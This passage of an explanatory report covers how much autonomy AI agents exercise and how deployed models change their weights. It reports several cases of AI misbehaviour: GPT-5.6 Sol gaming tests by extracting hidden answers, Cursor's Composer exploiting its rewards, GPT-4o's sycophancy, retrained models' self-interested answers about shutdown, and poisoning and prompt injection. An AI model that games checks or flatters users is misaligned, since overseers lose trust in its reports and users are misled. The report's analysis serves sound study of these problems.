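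A reasonable compromise is to ask the OECD's question about each important type of action instead of the whole system. The coding agent would have separate lines for edits, merges and the database, each recording who must agree and whether anyone can reverse the result. This is longer than a single grade but requires less judgement. The company running the agent can fill in much of it from its own permission settings, although a member of the public with only a one-paragraph description could not. A public register of AI systems might therefore have to use one grade per system, but it should at least name the action that the grade describes.

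## How much autonomy deployed systems exercise

An agent's permission settings show what it may do without asking, but not how well it would do those things or how often users let it do them. For example, a company might build a coding agent on a model that can fix most bugs without help, but ship it with a setting that requires approval for every command. One developer might leave the setting on, while another switches it off but watches the screen and interrupts every few minutes. The agent has a different amount of autonomy in each case, even though the model and product are the same.

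Capability, permission and use need different evidence. Evaluators test capability by giving an agent tasks to complete without human help. A product's documentation and code show how much autonomy it permits, and logs of real sessions show how much its users allow.

### What models can do alone

The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of capability, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

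To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h the 50% horizon and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

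p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success. At t = h this is one half. The 80% horizon is the t for which p(t) = 0.8, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of only two. Anyone deciding whether to leave an agent alone should care more about the second figure.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can run. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and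 had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025, was nearly five hours. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, or about eleven months at that rate, so the two figures are at least consistent.

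The trend is more certain than any single estimate. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate considerably. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, though Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are also estimates.

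To test how much these weaknesses matter, an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one expert typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour horizon would become 17 or 92 hours.

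*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the shape of the curve. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

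Cheating has become another source of error. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure seems right for an agent that will work unattended, since a user who wants working software gains nothing from a program that only passes the test.

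All of these figures come from self-contained tasks that a program can mark, and agents do worse on messier work. In the November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

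Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, Naam puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Horizons on METR's scale for comparable models would be 33 and 41 times as long, though these multiples are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from general benchmark scores. Even if the multiples are several times too large, a horizon of hours on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in an ordinary office.

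### What products permit

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents what 30 agent products allow. The team used language models to help find 95 candidates, then applied its criteria as of 31 December 2025. A product had to be able to make at least three tool calls by itself toward a broad goal, and to change things in its environment as well as describe them. It also had to be public, usable without programming skill and suited to general tasks. It needed some sign of influence too, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

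Seven authors then filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each author covered the same fields for every product, which makes the products easier to compare, and at least one other person checked every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them gave substantive comments. The authors did not test how the agents behave, so the index records what developers disclose about their products, and an agent could behave differently from its documentation.

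The index uses Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, which are defined by the user's role and range from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes.

| Type of product | Number | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent, L3 to L5 once it runs |

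Chat assistants rate lower mainly because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Two of the browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, give the user no way to get involved between the request and the result. An incoming email or a change in a database can trigger a workflow agent without any request.

These ranges are typical, but many products extend beyond them. Perplexity's ordinary search assistant is at L2, while its "deep research" mode is at L5. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, ranges from L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues note that users of such products may not anticipate which requests will lead to actions with real consequences. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the index also graded the most capable version a customer could easily set up, so its levels for workflow agents are closer to the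 maximum than the average.

Whether an agent needs approval also depends on its default settings. HubSpot's business agents ask for approval unless the customer changes this setting, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Three of the 30 products, all for developers, require confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop an agent, but four that run autonomously have none documented.

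Few developers publish safety tests of the whole agent rather than just the model inside it. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety reports for only four of the 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their case study of ChatGPT Agent, however, counts only two. Comet, at the top of the autonomy scale, has none. A test of the model alone leaves out the tools, the stored passwords and the approval steps. A model that reliably refuses to write a phishing email may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page once it controls a browser. Security researchers found weaknesses of this kind in Comet in 2025.

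An agent's code specifies exactly when the agent must stop and ask, while documentation is often vague about this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposes reading the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact, meaning what the agent can affect, and for oversight. The paper demonstrates the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. The assessment doesn't require running the agent, so it costs little and cannot itself cause harm. An assessor could see, for instance, that a program passes the model's commands straight to a computer with no confirmation step.

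Inspecting a system's code works well for determining what the system is permitted to do, but not for much else. For example, an assessor can see that the code includes a confirmation step but can't tell whether users read what they confirm. Most products in the index are also closed, and only seven publish the framework around the model, so an outside assessor would usually need the developer's cooperation.

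### How long users leave an agent running

The fullest evidence on use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. It draws on data from Anthropic's public API and from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. Thousands of other companies build products on Claude through the API, so the API data cover many kinds of agent. Anthropic can see individual tool calls in these data, such as a command to run some code, but cannot reliably link them into sessions. It can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but those data cover only one agent.

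Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

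Turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy because it also depends on the agent's speed and the task. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, which would shorten turns without giving the user any more control. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and an agent that splits work among several copies of itself does more per minute. Harder tasks make turns longer. Some long turns may also be unproductive, since 17% of users' interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

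Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise in automatic approval may occur because Claude Code asks for approval by default and users need time to find the setting. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

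Anthropic infers from these data that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if they depended only on capability. It also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, it compares METR's nearly five-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes.

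That last comparison is the weakest, and Anthropic warns that the two numbers measure different things. The 50% horizon measures how long a task takes a human, while turn length measures how long the agent works. An agent that worked seven times as fast as an expert would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the longest turns could already be near the model's limit. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which is too often to leave it unsupervised on them. The staff figures show that people intervened less as the agent got better, but this could happen even if the agent had no spare capability.

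The smooth growth is better evidence, since it suggests that people were extending more trust to models they already had. But a jump in capability would also look smooth if users switched to a new model over several weeks. An overhang seems likely for many everyday tasks, where people approve steps that the agent would almost always get right. These data don't show how large the overhang is.

### When the agent stops itself

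An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Human interruptions also increased with task complexity, but more slowly.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and get approval (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

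Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Claude's reasons for stopping only partly support this. An agent without a password must stop no matter how confident it is, and one that offers two designs may be doing so because of a product feature that makes it plan first. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

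On Mirsky's scale, an L3 agent recognises when a situation exceeds its competence, so the timing of its questions matters. Testing for this would require looking at the turns that ended badly and checking whether the agent had asked beforehand. Counting questions isn't enough, because an agent could ask constantly about trivial choices and never about a risky deletion.

### Risk and autonomy of single actions

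For the API, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means no consequences if something goes wrong, and 10 means that the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Some of the groups at the extremes were:

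| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting code to steal access keys, disguised as normal development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most groups had low risk, autonomy varied widely, and few groups were high in both. Anthropic believes that many cases like those in the first row are security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades really went through. The scores are more useful for comparing actions than as absolute values, since Claude assigned them by general judgement with no fixed criteria for each level.

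Anthropic judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. In the sample, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The low share of irreversible calls partly reflects the unit of counting. If an agent makes 99 calls to look up an order, check a policy and draft a reply, and then one call to send it, only 1% of its calls are irreversible, even though every task it completes ends with an irreversible action. Software engineering, which often involves long runs of file edits, also accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample. Measuring how many agents take irreversible actions, or how many tasks include one, would require counting agents or tasks, but Anthropic could not link the API calls into tasks.

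Its figures for human involvement can be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, for example because the text contained a message that the agent was only analysing. This error makes the 73% figure too high. Some human involvement may also go uncounted, because a customer's staff may review the results in a system that Anthropic can't see.

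People were also less involved in harder work. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic thinks this is probably because nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps. It also suspects that more of the complex tasks come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom, but it cannot see how experienced its API customers are.

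### Usage data since February 2026

The dip in the longest turns may have been brief. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's data show a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. If so, the release coincided with a change in turn length, which slightly weakens the argument from smooth growth.

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

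The June study also counts how many actions the agent takes after each prompt, a number that a faster model alone would not change. The average was around 10, and some prompts led to more than 100. The average was about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. It also rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five actions for a novice to 12 for an expert.

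Expertise in the June data means command of the task, whereas the February study looked at how long someone had used the tool. An accountant on their first day with Claude Code could therefore count as an expert in the June data. Both studies suggest that people who know more give the agent more autonomy, but the June result may simply reflect that a precise request lets the agent do more before it runs out of instructions.

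Uses of the agent changed more clearly. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Using the agent to operate software may make its mistakes more serious even if users supervise as closely as before, because a mistake in a live system can affect customers immediately.

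The published data show agents taking on a wider range of work, but they don't establish that typical users supervise less. The data also end in April 2026, so they don't cover the models with time horizons of a work week. The June study leaves out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no one is there to answer its questions. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and agents probably have the most autonomy there.

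## Learning in use: changes to the weights

The coding sessions did not change the weights of the Claude models used in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI fix a model's weights before release. A developer's corrections do not change the weights of such a model, although the company may later use the feedback to train a new version. Other systems do change their weights during use. A spam filter may adjust itself after every click, and a code-completion tool may get new weights several times a day.

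### The OECD's categories of model evolution

The OECD's 2022 classification framework, which contains the four levels of action autonomy, also sorts machine-learning models into three categories by how they evolve "in the field". A model with no evolution during operation learns from a fixed dataset and then stays as it is. A model that evolves through active interaction learns from data that its own actions produce. The OECD's example is a robot arm that learns to pick up a cup by trying repeatedly and getting feedback on which movements worked. A model that evolves through passive interaction must adapt to a stream of data it can't affect, such as stock prices.

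The difference between active and passive interaction matters because an active learner partly determines what it will learn from. If a spam filter blocks a message the user wanted, and the user never looks in the spam folder, the filter gets no correction. A program that forecasts share prices is passive, because the next day's prices show whether it was right, whatever it predicted. But it becomes active if enough money follows its forecasts to move the prices.

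The OECD asks about model evolution because a model that changes in use may behave in ways nobody foresaw. It also suggests a trade-off between a system's adaptiveness and the quality of its results, especially with real-time data, because conflicting data may arrive faster.

The OECD's categories have two weaknesses. The OECD says they describe how models acquire abilities "during the model-building process", so a robot arm that practises only in the factory could count as evolving in the field. The categories also do not clearly cover a model that stays fixed for two months until its developer retrains it on what users did.

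At the framework's launch in February 2022, the OECD's slide presentation *Enabling effective AI policies* classed the language model GPT-3 under "Evolution during operation". It probably belonged under "no evolution". *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that the weights of leading language models stay frozen after deployment, and that telling a chatbot it did well doesn't change them. The OECD may have had GPT-3's in-context learning in mind, but that doesn't change the weights either. OpenAI could also train new versions, but those changes would be made by OpenAI rather than result from the model's operation. The OECD may have misclassified GPT-3 because it lacked information, since the same slides note that classifying a model often takes more technical information than is public.

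### Three routes to new weights

A deployed system's weights can change through continuous online learning, periodic retraining on usage data, or replacement by a new version from the provider.

| Route | Who decides on a change | Tests before it takes effect | Ways to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Nobody decides on each change; engineers choose the rule that makes them | Usually none for each change | Reload a saved copy of the weights, if one exists |
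| Periodic retraining | The developer, or an automated process the developer set up | Tests of the complete new set of weights | Put the previous version back |
| Replacement | The provider | The provider's tests, and the customer's own if there is time | The provider can restore the old version; customers can use it only while the provider offers it |

Online learning is easiest to follow in a very small model. Suppose a spam filter looks only for the word "invoice" and has one weight, w, for it. When the word is present, the filter's estimate of the probability that the message is spam is

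p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

With w = 1.0 the score is 0.73. The filter blocks anything that scores 0.70 or more, so it blocks a genuine invoice from the user's plumber. The user finds the message in the spam folder and marks it as wanted. The filter then corrects its weight by the rule

new w = w − 0.5 × (p − y)

where y is the right answer (1 for spam, 0 for a wanted message) and 0.5 is the step size, which the engineers chose. The bigger the error, the more the weight moves. Here w falls to 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.63, and the score of the same message falls to 0.65. If the plumber sends it again, it will reach the inbox.

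The change takes effect with the next message, and nobody has checked what else it does. Fake invoices now score 0.65 too, so they also get through. If the user marks one as spam, w rises to about 0.81 and the score to 0.69, which is still below the threshold. After two opposite corrections, the filter still passes messages it used to block. Returning it exactly to its original state would require a saved copy of the old weight, and restoring that copy would send the plumber's invoices back to the spam folder.

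Real filters have many more weights, so one click usually has less effect. Engineers can also choose a smaller step, save copies of the filter regularly, or test each change on a stored set of messages before using it. Updating a filter with all of these precautions is close to periodic retraining.

In periodic retraining, the developer collects a batch of usage data and trains a copy of the model while the old version keeps serving users. The copy stays fixed while the developer tests it, and it replaces the old version only if it passes. The interval between updates can range from hours to months. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the slower kind, in which the company used programmers' feedback to guide new models for its coding assistant, Copilot. Programmers accepted the new model's suggestions 12% more often.

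Replacing a model may involve no learning from a customer's use of it. The provider trains a new version, perhaps on different data, and releases it under the name customers already use. The customer's system then behaves differently even though the customer hasn't changed it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

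Only online learning clearly fits the European Commission's phrase "self-learning capabilities". A replacement model would give different results for the same inputs, but the provider made that change. Periodic retraining is in between, because the data come from the system's own use but a person usually decides when to train and whether to release the result. An automated process that retrains and releases every few hours is hard to distinguish from self-learning.

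### Forgetting

The one-weight filter is a simple example of why models forget. Its weight stored an old lesson, that messages containing "invoice" tend to be spam, and the new lesson partly overwrote it. A neural network's knowledge is spread across many weights, each of which contributes to many abilities, so training the network on something new can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Researchers call a sudden and severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it more than 35 years ago in tiny networks, and Transformer reports that it is just as hard to avoid in modern language models. Some evidence suggests that larger models forget more.

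Developers can partly prevent a model from losing old skills when it is trained on new data. They can mix old training data with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but adapters work better for small updates than for large changes in skill.

Updating an agent's weights doesn't always cause more forgetting than keeping them frozen. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a system that updates the weights during deployment and reuses stored records of the agent's earlier attempts. On the one adversarial task they tried, this agent forgot less, and carried more over to later tasks, than an agent that only kept its experience in context. A single task is limited evidence, but the result counts against assuming that frozen weights are safer for retaining skills.

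Forgetting matters for safety because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of these are security professionals or annoyed programmers with a legitimate purpose. If the assistant learns from what satisfies people, it will gradually refuse less often. The results of tests done before its release will then no longer reflect how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

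That scenario is hypothetical, but experiments show that modest retraining can change a model's behavior well outside the subject of the training data. Kaplan retrained copies of two small open models on medical advice. Some copies were trained only on correct advice, some only on advice that was subtly harmful, and the rest on a mixture. He then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would accept being shut down or would take more resources than a task needed. Copies trained on a larger share of harmful advice gave more self-interested answers and complied more with harmful requests.

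One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share rose above three-quarters, and the change was visible at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share grew. A developer who tested the retrained model only in its normal mode, with reasoning on, could have approved it, and the worse answers would have appeared only when an operator switched reasoning off to save money. A single average over many kinds of question can also hide the problem, because the shifts were concentrated in a few of them. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in small models, so the results don't show how often ordinary updates cause it.

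### Poisoning by users, and Tay

If a system learns from its users, some of them can deliberately teach it badly, which is called data poisoning. Suppose the one-weight filter serves everyone on an email service. A spammer opens a few accounts, sends them messages with the word "invoice" and marks each one as wanted. The filter applies its rule correctly each time, but three clicks lower the score from 0.73 to about 0.50, and fake invoices now reach every inbox.

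The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes how, within hours, Tay was repeating users' abusive remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft soon took it offline.

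Microsoft reported in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that, before releasing the chatbot Tay, it had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the system under a range of conditions. Its earlier chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China without similar trouble. Microsoft attributed Tay's problems to a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked.

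Microsoft's chatbot Tay does not prove that users can corrupt a model's weights within a day, though people often cite it as proof. Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was or how Tay stored what it learned. A chatbot can repeat an insult without learning anything, and it can produce new ones by drawing on recent conversations while its weights stay the same. Tay is, however, good evidence that tests with cooperative users don't predict what hostile users will do.

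### Cursor's frequent retraining

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models on users' behaviour unusually often. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives the company a great deal of evidence about which suggestions people accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company uses that evidence.

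The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

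This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to stay silent when its chance of being right is lower than that, without anyone having to write a rule about when to interrupt.

Mathematically, the training method requires data from the current model, because acceptances collected before a weight change show how people responded to an earlier model. Cursor therefore has to release each new set of weights and collect data from users' ordinary work before it can take the next training step. Each round of release and data collection takes one and a half to two hours.

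According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Cursor released the resulting model on 12 September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. That made the tool more convenient, but it doesn't show that the code was better, because users can accept code with a bug in it.

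Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the new version, which it releases only if it finds no significant regression. In a comparison on live users, the changes made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

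Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued a broken command to one of its tools. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. This case makes an agent's questions harder to interpret, since the agent may recognise the limits of its competence or may only have learned that asking carried no penalty during training.

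Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people who want working software notice when they don't get it. This argument seems right for failures users can see, but weaker for hidden security flaws. Such a flaw might go unnoticed for months, and by then Cursor could have changed the weights hundreds of times.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

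OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, less often but for far more people. It had released five major updates in the year after the model's launch. In April 2025 it released one that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

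OpenAI's updates combine several changes that its staff have tested separately. During reinforcement learning, a mixture of reward signals scores the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery.

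Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release tests did not cover sycophancy, and its safety tests focused on what a malicious user could do. OpenAI decided to trust the test results and user feedback over the expert testers' impressions.

The trial with users was a poor check on this change because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would probably pass. Cursor has the same problem whenever it judges a model by the acceptance rate it trained the model to raise. A more independent check would be to test, for example, whether the model still tells users when a business plan is bad.

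OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI rewrote the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

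This process was more cautious than online learning because people chose the changes, tested a fixed model and decided to release it. The released model still flattered users, but the process made the update easier to reverse because OpenAI had an intact earlier version to restore. Restoring the old weights could not undo what users had done on the model's advice over the weekend.

### ChatGPT in 2023: behaviour and capability

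In 2023, users suspected that ChatGPT was changing without announcement. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In one test, they asked the models to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning before it answered, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four.

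Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an AI as Normal Technology article about the study's first version. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mainly from long and expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly adjust with cheaper training. A model may have an ability but not show it in response to a given prompt.

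They also found that every number in the first version of the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they added 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly everything prime and the June version called nearly everything composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

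Chen and colleagues then revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and the figures above come from that version. The June model does seem to have been guessing, since it answered "composite" about 99% of the time. The March model doesn't seem to have relied on guessing alone, because giving the same answer every time would have scored about 50%. The choice of composites probably explains why the two groups disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, most of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model seems to have recognised these easy composites and guessed on the rest.

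Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore too harsh on the March model, but their distinction still fits the evidence. The March model scored only 59.6% without an instruction to reason step by step. Most of its advantage came from following that instruction, which the June model had largely stopped doing. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back.

This did little to help companies that had built products on GPT-4, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, because software that depended on the old behaviour could break. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that developers come to trust a certain behaviour, which then changes without their knowing. OpenAI let customers keep using a dated snapshot of the model, but at the time only for a few months.

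The pattern of a model's scores over time can indicate whether its weights changed through continuous learning or were replaced with a new version. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly and found that its scores moved in steps. On questions about Wikipedia passages, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and its results then stayed stable until a further change between June and July. These steps suggest that OpenAI was replacing versions, since continuous learning would more likely have changed the scores gradually.

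### Whether any leading model learns continuously

Published accounts from 2026 consistently describe leading general-purpose models as having fixed weights between releases. In January the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale "hasn't arrived for frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. In July *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that included one built on Claude Sonnet 5, described the agents' models as frozen at deployment and stored what the agents learned in an external memory. In late November *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) still treated freezing after training as the norm. These accounts don't rule out frequent unannounced updates, because providers disclose little about when they change a model. Of the deployed systems discussed here, Composer comes closest to continual learning, but it learns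 in tested batches and specialises in programming.

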